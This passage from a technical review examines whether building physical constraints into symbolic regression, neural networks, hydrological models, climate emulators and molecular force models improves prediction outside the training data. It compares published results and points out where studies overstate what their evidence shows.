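| SYMLANG | 0.031 | 0.063 | 2.0 | 83.7% |
| SYMLANG without grammar | – | 0.114 | – | 66.2% |
| SYMLANG without language model | – | 0.089 | – | 72.4% |
| PySR | 0.074 | 0.162 | 2.2 | 61.3% |
| SINDy | 0.143 | 0.341 | 2.4 | 34.9% |

SYMLANG's out-of-distribution error was 61% lower than PySR's, but both programs' errors roughly doubled outside the training range. If SYMLANG's error had grown by the same factor as PySR's, it would have reached 0.068 instead of 0.063, so nearly all of its advantage comes from better overall accuracy rather than better extrapolation.

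Removing the grammar raised the OOD error from 0.063 to 0.114, about half the gap to PySR's error. Removing any other single component had a smaller effect. The run without the grammar also took 4.2 times as long, so a shortage of computing time doesn't explain its result. The share of systems whose law the search missed rose from 16% to 34%. This suggests that the grammar works mostly by helping the search find the right law, which then also holds at three times the range. On LLM-SRBench, too, methods that recovered the correct form more often had lower OOD errors.

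The comparison with PySR may also favour SYMLANG because its language model may have been trained on some of the test equations. Baig and Gillani fine-tuned the model on data generated partly from the Feynman physics benchmark and BioModels, a database of biological models, and some of the test systems come from the same two sources. Without the language model, SYMLANG still had a much lower OOD error than PySR, so the grammar's contribution doesn't depend on memorised equations.

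Conserved quantities such as energy drifted 60 times less in SYMLANG's OOD predictions than in PySR's, but its prediction error was only 2.6 times lower. Baig and Gillani attribute the low drift to SYMLANG's grammar, but the system enforces conservation only through a soft penalty while fitting constants. Removing that penalty raised the OOD error to 0.079.

They contradict themselves about where the constraints help most. They say the improvement over PySR in finding exact laws was largest in classical mechanics (22.8 percentage points) and smallest in nonlinear oscillators (23.1), but in their results thermodynamics gained the most (23.6) and population dynamics the least (19.6). They attribute the supposed lead of mechanics to energy conservation, but the oscillators, which lack simple conservation laws, gained just as much.

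### Better search control

Some researchers think the way a program uses its language model matters more than the equations the model writes. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* compares several ways of using the model. The model can write equations, judge the ones PySR finds, or only choose the variables, operators and maximum complexity for PySR's next search. In the last case, the program uses fixed numerical criteria to select which equations to keep.

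On 74 textbook physics equations, results were most accurate when the language model chose the search settings, and slightly less accurate when it acted as a judge. Choosing the settings used 4.1% of the tokens LLM-SR used. On seven harder problems, searches in which the language model wrote the equations did almost perfectly on a reaction and on Oscillator 1 but failed on bacterial growth and stress–strain. The paper's explanation is that these searches succeed when the law resembles something the model has memorised.

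That failure on bacterial growth conflicts with the low *E. coli* errors that both Shojaee's and Xiao's teams found for LLM-SR. Different measures may explain some of this. The harder problems are scored by the share of predictions within 10% of the true value, which penalises small absolute errors wherever growth is close to zero. Such errors barely change NMSE.

Limiting the set of operators puts a hard constraint on an equation's form, and any benefit could come from having fewer operators or from choosing them well. *LLM-ACES* (2026) compares a system in which a language model chooses the operators afresh each round with simpler ways of restricting them. One alternative used a fixed set chosen with knowledge of the true equations. Another used validation scores, without a language model, to learn which operators to use, and did worse than the fixed set on 15 systems with the same budget.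 The paper concludes that the gain comes from matching the operators to the system and the state of the search, rather than from restriction alone.

Cham and colleagues improved a search with an even simpler method, giving the language model feedback on the search so far. Their basic version supplies only the problem description. The next version adds an automatic summary of the leading equations, their errors, unused inputs and constants that the data do not determine precisely. The summary contains nothing specific to biology or physics. Adding it lowered the median ID error 165-fold and the median OOD error 40-fold, from 0.0024 to 0.00006, with the same number of calls to the language model. PG-SR's refinement stage provides similar feedback, which may account for part of its lead over LLM-SR.

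Adding a second language model as a critic did not help further. The critic read the same kind of diagnostics and suggested changes, but with it the search repeated itself more often and explored fewer kinds of equation. The critic also used 24 of the 125 calls, so the test does not isolate the quality of its advice. Cham and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Li, *Dictionaries, not Darwin*, as evidence that choosing equations from a fixed dictionary can sometimes beat evolving them with a language model.

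## Building constraints into neural networks

A neural network computes its output in layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve such as tanh, an S-shape that runs from −1 to 1. Training changes the weights and biases step by step to lower a loss, usually the squared error on the data. The resulting formula is too long to read or to give to a solver. A program can instead add the constraint to the loss, correct the network's output to satisfy it, or choose a network structure that satisfies it whatever the weights are.

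### What networks predict far from their data

The activation function determines what an unconstrained network predicts far outside the training range. Dakhmouche and Gorji prove that tanh and sigmoid networks approach a constant exponentially there. The rate depends on the weights. For example, tanh(x) comes within 1% of its limit at x = 2.65, but tanh(0.1x) does so only at x = 26.5. Levelling off is correct for the gas curve x/(1 + x) but eventually wrong for a quadratic, however well the network fits the data.

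Dakhmouche and Gorji attribute poor extrapolation to the repetition of one kind of building block. Their formal argument covers only models whose parts all satisfy the same linear differential equation, which tanh units do not. They tested the idea by replacing a standard network with a weighted sum of smaller networks of different depths. The mean squared error outside the training range fell from 1.17 to 0.08 on a sine wave and from 0.22 to 0.15 on a quadratic, but it rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on tanh, which levels off as the standard network does. On electricity data, the improvement was 23% for the shortest forecast window but only 1% for the longest. This fits their theorem, because a sum of functions that flatten also flattens, so the new design can help only fairly near the training data.

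### Penalties at chosen points

A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, adds a known equation to the loss. Suppose the network u(x, t) should give a fluid's velocity at position x and time t, and the fluid obeys the Burgers equation, where ν is the viscosity:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²

Training then works as follows:

1. At points where u is known, such as the starting state and the edges, the program computes the mean squared error, L_u.
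2. At other points, called collocation points, it computes the network's derivatives and subtracts the right side of the equation from the left. This needs no measurements. The mean square of the differences is L_f.
3. It adjusts the weights to minimise αL_u + βL_f. The original 2019 method sets both α and β to 1.

An inequality needs a one-sided penalty. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the usual form, which penalises only the positive part of a violation. To stop f from falling as x rises, for example, the loss can include the square of max(0, −∂f/∂x).

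In the Burgers example, the equation and its initial and boundary conditions determine the whole solution, so the network is solving a known equation. A scientist who knows only that mass is conserved must instead use data to choose among the many laws that conserve it. Success at solving a known equation is therefore weak evidence that constraints help a network learn an unknown one.

Even a complete law does not guarantee extrapolation if the penalty for violating it applies only within the training range. In *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023) trained PINNs on four equations from time 0 to 0.5 and tested them up to time 1. On the Burgers equation, the error relative to the size of the solution rose from 0.003 inside the training period to 0.53 outside it. The average violation of the equation rose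 from 0.008 to 1.2, so the network's predictions no longer satisfied the law. Once the fit inside the training period was good, bigger networks, more training points and longer training did not improve extrapolation.

The networks did much better on two diffusion problems than on the Burgers equation. The solution to one of the diffusion problems is e⁻ᵗ sin(πx), a wave that shrinks but keeps its shape, whereas the Burgers solution changes shape as the wave steepens. Fesser and colleagues found that the networks handled shrinking waves but not a changing mix of long and short ones.

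When the law is known, a simple remedy is to put collocation points in the later period too, though this turns extrapolation back into equation solving. In another of their experiments, they first trained networks on Burgers equations with three other viscosities, then retrained only the last layer for a new viscosity. This cut error in the later period by 82% if the first stage covered times 0 to 1, and by 51% if it stopped at 0.5. Only the 51% is a gain in extrapolation over time, because the longer first stage already included the later period. Both versions fitted the training period less well than a network trained from scratch.

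Physical knowledge can also be added as extra training data. *Learning Data-Efficient and Generalizable Neural Operators via Fundamental Physics Knowledge* (2026) trains networks on simulations of both an equation and its simplified basic form. This lowered errors at physical parameters far from those in training, but it also lowered in-distribution errors, so part of the gain comes from better accuracy overall.

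### A tank with two outlets

Suppose water flows into a tank at 10 litres per second and leaves through two pipes, and the water level stays constant. The outflows must add up to 10, but imperfect meters record 7 and 4. A network flexible enough to output any pair of values y₁ and y₂ could minimise

(y₁ − 7)² + (y₂ − 4)² + λ(y₁ + y₂ − 10)²

The minimum leaves an excess of 1/(1 + 2λ) litres per second:

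| Method | Outflow 1 | Outflow 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 6.67 | 3.67 | 10.33 |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 6.52 | 3.52 | 10.05 |
| Projection | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10 |

The penalty never quite removes the excess. Raising λ helps, but penalties often make training harder and need delicate tuning, according to *A Geometry-Adaptive Deep Variational Framework for Phase Discovery in the Landau-Brazovskii Model* (2026). Gomes argues for building knowledge into networks but concedes that such models can be hard to train and do not always fully satisfy the laws.

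Projection replaces the output with the nearest one that obeys the constraint. For the tank, the program subtracts half the excess from each outflow. For any set of independent linear equations Ay = b, the corrected output is

ỹ = y − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Ay − b)

The Landau-Brazovskii paper uses the same idea for a density that varies over space. It subtracts the network's average output from the output at every point, which fixes the total mass.

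Now suppose the inflow is 20, outside the training range, and the true outflows are 15 and 5. The network's raw outputs are 12 and 6.

| Method | Outflow 1 | Outflow 2 | Sum | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 12 | 6 | 18 | 10 |
| Projection | 13 | 7 | 20 | 8 |
| Outflow 2 as the remainder | 12 | 8 | 20 | 18 |

If the true values obey a linear balance, projecting a network's outputs onto that balance can never increase the squared error, because projection removes only the part of the error that violates the balance. Suppose two outflows must sum to 20 and their true values are 15 and 5. If the raw outputs differ by 6, they still differ by 6 after projection, although the true difference is 10. Outputs of 5 and 15 already sum to 20, so projection would not change them, even though they are the wrong way round.

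The last row shows an alternative that *DAE-HardNet* (2025) calls predict-and-complete, in which the network predicts some outputs and the equation determines the others. The result also balances exactly, but here the method applies the whole correction to the second pipe and increases the error.

If the tank is filling, the constraint is wrong. When 3 of the 20 litres per second stay in the tank, the true outflows add up to 17, which is closer to the raw sum of 18 than to the projected 20. More generally, *Physical AI* states that a system exchanging heat or liquid with its surroundings needs a balance equation instead of a rule that its energy or mass stays constant.

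### Tests of exact constraints

Projection can also produce impossible values. If the inflow is 2 and the raw outputs are 5 and 1, it returns 3 and −1. A layer that also enforces inequalities can prevent this. *HardNet* (2024) provides a direct formula for certain linear constraints and proves that the network can still approximate any function that satisfies them. For nonlinear constraints, *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) corrects the output iteratively inside the network, which requires solving a small problem for every prediction.

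*Pinet* (2025), which trains networks to solve optimisation problems, explains that adding the layer only after training often works badly because the allowed point nearest to the unconstrained optimum is not usually the best one.

Exact conservation matters most when a network repeatedly uses its own output as its next input. A model that gains 0.1% in mass at each step has 65% too much mass after 500 steps. *Physics-Constrained Neural Surrogate for Domain Growth Prediction in Systems with Conserved Kinetics* (2026) tested this in a model that predicts how mixtures separate, by removing the projection and keeping the penalty. The penalty alone could not guarantee conservation over long runs.

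Exact constraints have also improved accuracy. In *Physics-constrained neural networks for surrogate modeling of lossless periodic structures* (2026), an energy-conserving network predicted how optical gratings scatter light with lower test error than an unconstrained network, at all three wavelengths and for both design families. *An Exterior-Embedding Neural Operator Framework for Preserving Conservation Laws* (2025) reports that adding a correction module gave improvements of up to 37.7% across six problems. Neither result distinguishes robustness to new conditions from better accuracy everywhere.

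### Structures that obey a law for any weights

The tank's network could output a single number s between 0 and 1 and set the outflows to sQ and (1 − s)Q, where Q is the inflow. They then balance and are never negative, whatever the weights are. Some river models conserve water in a similar way. *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework* (2026) fixes the temperatures at the two ends of a layer, x = 0 and x = 1, by writing

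T(x, t) = T_L + x(T_R − T_L) + x(1 − x)N(x, t)

The network N can take any finite value without changing the temperature at either end, because its factor x(1 − x) is zero there. The formula does not constrain how the temperature between the ends changes over time.

Equivariant networks build in symmetry. If R rotates a system, the prediction must rotate with it, so f(Rx) = R f(x). For forces between bodies, one way to ensure this is

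force on body i = Σⱼ φ(rᵢⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)

where a network φ depends only on the distance rᵢⱼ between two bodies. Rotation leaves the distances unchanged and turns the arrows xᵢ − xⱼ. The forces within each pair are also equal and opposite, so total momentum stays constant. *Physically consistent and uncertainty-aware learning of spatiotemporal dynamics* (2025) uses the same link between symmetry and momentum in a projection layer for simulations that vary over space and time.

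Building a symmetry into a network can make it as accurate on some unseen cases as on those it was trained on. For example, if a network with built-in rotational symmetry has learned the force between two bodies lying side by side, it predicts the force equally accurately when one is above the other, even if the training data contain no such arrangement. The symmetry does not help it predict the force at distances missing from the training data.

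*Scale-Consistent Learning for Partial Differential Equations* (2025) uses the fact that a small patch cut from a solution and enlarged must solve a rescaled version of the same problem. A small enough patch of a complicated input looks simple. Unlike the bounds on Rademacher complexity, the paper's error bound covers complicated inputs outside the training conditions. It depends on the training error, the error at the boundaries and how inconsistent the network's predictions are across scales.

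### Monotonic networks and an unwritten assumption

A network's output never falls as its input rises if all its weights are zero or positive and its fixed curves never fall. With one layer of tanh units,

f(x) = Σ vₖ tanh(wₖx + bₖ)

has the slope Σ vₖwₖ(1 − tanh²(wₖx + bₖ)). No term can be negative when every vₖ and wₖ is at least zero.

In *Constrained neural softening functions for the Mullins effect in parameter-dependent materials*, Klein, Fey and colleagues (2026) used such networks to describe how rubber softens after its first stretch. They fitted each version 100 times from random starting weights. Only about a third of the unconstrained fits behaved reasonably outside the calibration data, and the others predicted that stress would rise as the rubber was released. The constrained tanh versions gave consistently good results.

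A constrained version with sigmoid curves obeyed the same physical conditions as one of the tanh versions, yet many of its fits collapsed just outside the calibration range. This happened because its biases were free, so the steepest part of a curve could lie just beyond the data. In that tanh version, the biases and inputs also had to be non-negative, which kept every unit on the part of its curve that flattens. This in effect added a constraint that changes must level off, which none of the listed conditions required.

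Requiring part of the softening formula to rise with the rubber's stored energy gave similar accuracy to requiring it to fall, and holding it constant did nearly as well. The unconstrained fits suggest that for some mixtures this part rises at low energy and falls at high energy, so neither monotonic rule was right throughout. Much of the constraints' benefit probably came from limiting the network's flexibility.

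### What explains the success of Hamiltonian networks

A Hamiltonian network learns one function H(q, p) of position q and momentum p, and derives the motion from its slopes:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Along any predicted path, the learned energy H changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q), which is zero. The network therefore conserves H exactly, apart from numerical error.

The learned energy can differ from the true energy. Suppose a mass on a spring has a true energy of p²/2 + 0.5q² and a learned energy of p²/2 + 0.6q². When the mass is released from rest at q = 1, its true energy is 0.5 and its learned energy is 0.6. The learned energy stays at 0.6 along the predicted path. At q = 0 both energies equal p²/2, so the true energy is also 0.6, a rise of 20%.

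Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, tested which built-in assumption explains why Hamiltonian networks predict well. They compared these networks with neural ODEs, which learn the rates of change directly, on simulated pendulums over periods 20 times as long as in training. The Hamiltonian networks usually predicted the motion better, but when a Hamiltonian network and a neural ODE had similar prediction errors, they also violated conservation of the true energy by similar amounts.

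Gruver and colleagues penalised neural ODEs for departing from Hamiltonian structure. Even the best penalty strength brought almost no benefit, and the networks closest to that structure sometimes predicted worse. A much simpler constraint closed most of the gap between neural ODEs and Hamiltonian neural networks. It set the rate of change of position equal to velocity, so the network had to learn only the acceleration. A gap remained for pendulums described by angles, where the energy has a simpler formula than the acceleration.

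In tests on simulated robots with motors and contacts, Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on every system, and neural ODEs with the velocity rule did best. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) raises the same objection to Hamiltonian networks, that real engineered systems rarely conserve energy. The velocity rule still holds when there is friction, but plain neural ODEs beat both alternatives on two other systems, a magnetic pendulum and a rotor.

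These experiments mostly measure how errors build up over time. A pendulum with constant energy keeps returning to a limited range of states, so a long run is a milder test than starting it at a much higher energy.

### Enforcing a rule across a phase transition

Fesser and colleagues applied the penalty only inside the training period, which leaves open whether a penalty in the unseen region would have helped. Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, applied one there. Their first example is the free energy of a magnet at temperature T and magnetisation m:

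f = (1 − 1.5/T)m²/2 + (1.5/T)³m⁴/12 + 0.01

Above T = 1.5 the lowest energy is at m = 0 and the material is not magnetic. Below 1.5 the first term turns negative, and the energy curve has two minima, one for each direction of magnetisation. The training data covered temperatures from 2 to 3, and the test data covered 1 to 2.

The PINN's loss function penalised violations of the symmetry f(T, m) = f(T, −m) at points in both regions. A "gray-box" model used the correct form a(T)m² + b(T)m⁴ + c(T), with small networks for the three coefficients. A second example used electron measurements from a superconductor, with penalties for negative intensity and changes in total intensity. Its gray-box model assumed a single peak on a straight background.

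| Model | Magnet, OOD NMSE | Superconductor, OOD NMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| PINN | 1.8 | 0.19 |
| Gray-box | 0.12 | 10 |
| Polynomial | 0.048 | 0.038 |

The PINN's magnet curves were symmetric but had no double valley. A curve with a single valley at m = 0 is also symmetric, so the penalty did not favour two. This explains why the penalty did not help, but not why the PINN's error was nine times the plain network's. Wei and colleagues tried many sizes for the plain network and only one for the PINN, so the penalty may not have caused the larger error.

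The gray-box model failed on the magnet at one step, the small network's prediction of a(T). To produce two valleys, a(T) must become negative below T = 1.5, but the network was trained only on positive values, between 0.125 and 0.25, and its prediction never crossed zero. Building in the correct form in m was not enough because the model still relied on a network for the dependence on temperature.

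The polynomials recovered the double valley, but Wei and colleagues made this slightly easier in some of the five examples. For an electron moving through a vibrating crystal, they fixed the degree at four because that is the lowest even degree that can reproduce the change at the transition. This choice uses knowledge of the unseen side of the transition.

In one example, a fluid heated from below, the plain network had the lowest error of all the methods (0.018, against 0.032 for the polynomial). The training data came from strong heating, which makes the fluid circulate, and the test used weaker heating. The plain network uses tanh functions, so its output levels off outside the range of its training data. This happened to be nearly right, because the temperature profile stops depending on the heating once the fluid is still. The network was less accurate than the polynomial at predicting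 the heating level at which circulation starts (10.8% error, against 5.0%).

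## Tests on rivers, climate and molecules

Rivers allow a harder test than simulated pendulums or magnets. Hydrologists have decades of measurements from hundreds of rivers, including a few floods far larger than the rest. They can train a network on ordinary years and test it on the floods, or train it on some regions and test it on others. They can also compare networks with and without a constraint to conserve water.

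Most of these studies use CAMELS, a public dataset of daily weather and river flow for 671 basins in the United States. A basin is the land that drains to one point on a river. The usual score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is hydrologists' name for R² and equals 1 − NMSE. Higher is better. The scores below are medians across basins.

### A network that cannot lose water

The data-driven model in these tests is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It processes weather data one day at a time and carries a set of numbers, called cell states, from each day to the next, with no requirement that they represent amounts of water. Each day the network computes gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that control how much of each state to keep, how much to add to it and how much of it to pass on.

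*MC-LSTM* (2021) describes a version in which each cell state is a store of water in millimetres. Suppose three stores hold 40 mm in total, and then 20 mm of rain falls. The input gate splits the rain into fractions that add up to 1, and another gate moves water between stores without changing the total. If the stores then hold 30, 20 and 10 mm, and the output gate releases 20%, 10% and 50% of them, 6 + 2 + 5 = 13 mm leaves and 47 mm stays. The third store is a "trash cell" for water that evaporates or seeps away unmeasured, so its 5 mm is not counted and the predicted river flow is 6 + 2 = 8 mm.

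The trash cell weakens the conservation constraint. It can absorb a great deal of water, so conservation sets no useful lower limit on the flow, but over any period the flow cannot exceed the recorded rain plus the water already in store. In the original tests, the conserving network had a better NSE than the traditional water-conserving models and a slightly worse one than the ordinary LSTM.

### Floods larger than any in training

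In *Deep learning rainfall-runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2021) trained both networks on 498 basins. In one experiment they trained only on years without a flood above the five-year level, which a river exceeds in one year out of five on average, and tested on years with larger floods. For comparison they tuned the Sacramento model, a traditional model made of connected water stores, on the same training years. They also included the US government's National Water Model, which they could not retune and whose calibration years did not exclude large floods.

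| Model | NSE, split by date | NSE, years with larger floods |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Sacramento model | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| National Water Model | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Scores rise in flood years because more variable flow increases the denominator of NMSE, so only scores within a column are comparable. The two networks performed equally well when the data were split by date. On the larger floods, the conserving network's NMSE was 0.23, about a fifth higher than the ordinary LSTM's 0.19. It underestimated the top 2% of flows by 24%, compared with 17% for the LSTM.

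Frame and colleagues had expected the opposite, because an ordinary LSTM can lose some of the water from a record storm, while the conserving network must account for all of it. But the conserving network can send some of that water to its trash cell. They also argue that a constraint adds value only if it helps training find a better fit, because it can only reduce the set of functions the network can represent. This is too narrow, because a constraint can also exclude functions that fit the ordinary years but fail on the floods. Conservation with a trash cell probably excludes few of these functions.

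Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, ran a similar test on 531 basins with a much more restrictive design. Their hybrid uses an LSTM to set the parameters of HBV, a traditional model that passes water through four stores by fixed formulas. Over the whole test period, the LSTM alone had an NSE of 0.75, the hybrid 0.71 and HBV alone 0.64. For floods beyond the 25-year level, the LSTM and the hybrid had similar errors in peak height, and the differences between them were smaller than those from retraining with new random weights. For the rarest floods, all the models' errors were close to 60%.

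The two models failed for different reasons. The LSTM's prediction is a weighted sum of values between −1 and 1, plus a constant, so it has an upper limit however hard it rains. For this network the limit was 83.9 mm a day and the highest prediction was 78.9 mm, while a few of the largest floods exceeded 200 mm. The hybrid's water stores have no such limit, and it did better on the rarest floods in the Pacific Northwest, where several were above the LSTM's limit. This test exaggerates the problem, because including large floods in the training data would raise the limit.

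The hybrid's weakness was HBV, which sends all water through its stores and so flattens sudden floods. This probably explains why the LSTM did better in dry regions, where intense rain can run straight off the ground.

Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026), in *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation*, gave an hourly version of this hybrid a fast route for rain that the ground cannot absorb in time. Together with a wider range of release rates, this hardly changed the overall NSE (0.710 against 0.706) but lowered the error in flood peaks of every size. For floods beyond the 100-year level, the peak error was about 39%, compared with 59% for an hourly LSTM. The LSTM had the better overall NSE (0.726). It also used different rainfall data, so the physics may not explain all of the hybrid's advantage on peaks.

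### When the rain gauge is wrong

Enforcing conservation of water can make a hydrological model worse, even though the law is true. The law applies to the rain that fell, which can differ from the recorded rainfall that the model receives.

Suppose 100 mm of rain falls on a basin, the gauges record 70 mm, and 80 mm runs off. If 5 mm is available from storage, a conserving network can predict at most 75 mm of runoff. An ordinary LSTM can learn that 70 mm of recorded rain produces 80 mm of flow in this basin, if the gauges' error is consistent. Recording too much rain affects the conserving network less, because it can send the surplus to the trash cell. A traditional model that limits evaporation by the available heat has fewer ways to remove the surplus, so more of it is added to the predicted flow.

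Acuña Espinoza and colleagues show two extreme floods in Oregon that the hybrid underestimated. In both, more water flowed out than the recorded rain supplied. The rainfall records may have been too low, or melting snow may have added water that HBV's snow routine failed to reproduce.

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, measured how much predictive accuracy is lost by enforcing mass conservation across 530 basins. They used two rainfall records, Daymet and NLDAS, which give different rainfall totals. They tested the models on different years from those used for training, but did not select the test years for extreme floods.

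| Rainfall record | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Sacramento model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

With Daymet, the Sacramento model predicted too much long-run flow in the eastern half of the country, so the paper concludes that Daymet overstates the rain. Both networks largely learned to correct for this, as one would expect of the conserving network given its trash cell. Conservation accounts for about 0.01 of the 0.12 gap between the LSTM and the Sacramento model on Daymet.

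The same paper concludes that conservation laws generally harm river prediction, but these scores don't support so strong a claim. With NLDAS data, the conserving network did better than the ordinary one in 282 basins and worse in 249, on a score related to NSE. The earlier experiment on large floods gives clearer evidence of harm.

Missing flows, such as groundwater entering from outside the basin or unmeasured water lost to farms and cities, cause the same difficulty as bad gauges. *A Mass Conservation Relaxed (MCR) LSTM Model for Streamflow Simulation Across CONUS* therefore lets the network add or remove some water that the records do not explain. This can correct for a missing flow, but it also weakens the upper limit that strict conservation provided.

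Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, built strict and relaxed versions of a network that tracks water on a map grid, and tested them in a snowy Colorado basin. They trained the network only on river flow, which it predicted competitively. But it removed snow water from the system during winter instead of holding it for the spring melt. Mass conservation allows this error because it requires all water to be accounted for but does not specify where the water goes or when.

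### Regions without gauges

Many rivers have no gauge. In *The suitability of differentiable, physics-informed machine learning hydrologic models for ungauged regions*, Feng, Beck and colleagues (2023) tested an LSTM and an HBV hybrid on such rivers in two ways. First they withheld random groups of basins, most of which had training basins nearby. Then they divided the country into seven regions and withheld one region at a time. They ran both tests with two rainfall records, Maurer and Daymet.

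| Withheld basins | Rainfall record | LSTM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | Maurer | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Random groups | Daymet | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Whole regions | Maurer | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Whole regions | Daymet | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The hybrid's advantage grew as the tests moved further from the training data. With the Maurer forcing data, the hybrid went from slightly behind the other model to clearly ahead. The two models were about equally good on random basins, so this is a gain in robustness and not just in general accuracy.

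Ten-year trends in flow show a larger difference. For trends in mean annual flow, the LSTM's R² fell from 0.87 on random basins to 0.64 on whole regions, while the hybrid's stayed at about 0.88. For trends in high flows, the LSTM's R² fell from 0.76 to 0.27, while the hybrid's stayed at about 0.77. The tests used places the model had not seen, but the trends cover the same ten years as the training data, so they do not test predictions of future climate.

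The choice of rainfall record also affected the hybrid more than the LSTM. On random basins, switching from Maurer to Daymet raised the hybrid's NSE by 0.05 and the LSTM's by 0.01. Feng and colleagues suggest that Maurer has a larger bias, which a mass-conserving model cannot correct. This seems to conflict with evidence that Daymet overstates rain in the east, but a record can have the wrong total and still show accurately when and where the rain fell.

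HBV imposes more than conservation, and Feng and colleagues name two restrictions that might explain the result. A basin's fixed characteristics, such as soil and slope, can influence the hybrid only through HBV's parameters, and all flow has to follow HBV's formulas. An ordinary LSTM can mix these characteristics with the weather at almost every step, which gives it more ways to learn patterns that hold only in the training regions.

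Evidence from a network without physical laws supports the first explanation. *EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for environmental models, includes the EA-LSTM, in which the fixed characteristics control only the input gate. The EA-LSTM scored lower than the ordinary LSTM on basins with gauges (0.633 against 0.674) but higher on basins without gauges (0.529 against 0.484). Limiting how a network uses local information can therefore improve its predictions in new places, and some of the hybrid's advantage may be unrelated to conserving water.

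### Passing one physical test and failing another

A good score on past flow is weak evidence that a model conserves water. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple water-store model with a hidden loss of 15% of its water. It still had an NSE of 0.93, compared with 0.97 for the version that loses none.

Their benchmark in effect checks whether finished models obey constraints. It generates artificial weather and runs 37 tests, many of which change one input and compare the predictions before and after. For example, extra rain should not reduce the predicted flow. Among the models that received a score, networks and their hybrids passed 74% of tests, and traditional models passed 76%.

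Five versions of one mass-conserving network, saved at different points in its training, balanced their water budgets to within 0.001% of the rain. Each still failed between two and six other tests. The version with the least training failed two, and one with much more training failed six. When the benchmark doubled a storm, one version's runoff rose by 1.17 times the added rain. This is a strange response for a basin, but conservation permits it because the extra water can come from storage.

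A publicly released LSTM for flood forecasting turned only 35 of 526 mm (7%) of added extreme rain into runoff, while a simple model that conserves water turned between 56% and 100% of such rain into runoff. The LSTM had to run with stand-in values for some of its inputs, so the result may not describe the full forecasting system, but a soil that holds 320 mm cannot absorb the other 491 mm.

An HBV hybrid passed the extreme-rain test and a test with warmer air, but failed six others. When the benchmark turned snowfall into rain, the hybrid's runoff changed by 35% of the precipitation, exceeding the 5% limit. Its stores and formulas did not guarantee a sensible response to every change in the weather.

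### A warmer climate

Global climate models divide the atmosphere into columns too wide to show individual clouds, so some researchers train networks on finer simulations to predict how clouds heat and moisten each column. A network trained on today's climate has to work in a warmer one, and simulations can supply the correct answers for both climates.

Enforcing conservation helps little with this shift. When vapour condenses, the vapour lost from the air must match the water gained by clouds and rain, and the heating must match the heat released. A network can satisfy both rules while predicting half the correct amount of condensation, because the rules only constrain its outputs relative to each other and don't specify how they should change with temperature.

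Warming mainly changes the inputs. Near sea level, air at 27°C can hold about 22 grams of water vapour per kilogram, and air at 31°C about 28 grams. If the air holds 80% of its maximum in both cases (a relative humidity of 80%), it contains about 17.6 grams in the cooler climate and 22.4 in the warmer one. A network trained only on values up to 22 grams would have to extrapolate in the warmer climate, but if it received relative humidity instead, its input would be 80% in both.

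*Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (2020) compared three networks in a simulation 4°C warmer than the training climate: one unconstrained, one with rescaled inputs, and one with both inputs and outputs rescaled. The successful versions relied on the Clausius–Clapeyron equation, which gives how much water vapour air can hold at each temperature.

*Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021) rescaled the inputs for humidity, temperature and the heat carried from the surface by evaporation, one after another. It converted the temperature profile into a measure of buoyancy, or how readily a parcel of air would rise. On a simulated planet covered by ocean, the error in the warmer climate fell with each change. With all three changes, the mean squared error was within about 25% of that of a network trained directly in the warmer climate.

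Rescaling the inputs constrains the function, much as a symmetry does. Two states with the same relative humidity, buoyancy and other rescaled inputs must produce the same prediction, whatever their temperatures. This resembles AI Feynman's replacement of two inputs by their difference, except that here a physicist supplies the relationship. A model can have this invariance without conserving energy, and vice versa.

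The assumption may not hold for every process. *CERA* (2025) uses these rescaled inputs as a benchmark in another test with a 4°C warmer sea surface. It leaves out heating by radiation because radiation may not have the same climate-invariant inputs as clouds and rain. A model with the wrong inputs could fit the present climate well and fail only after the warming.

### Forces between atoms

In molecular simulations, a program repeatedly predicts the force on every atom and moves the atoms a tiny step. The networks used for this usually predict the energy E of an arrangement of atoms and calculate the force from the slope of the energy, F = −∂E/∂x, which conserves energy by construction. Other networks predict the forces directly, which is faster, and some researchers have argued that these networks can learn energy conservation from the data.

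A particle on a two-dimensional spring shows why a small force error may not be enough. The true force is (−x, −y). Consider two networks:

Network A: (−1.01x, −1.01y)

Network B: (−x − 0.01y, −y + 0.01x)

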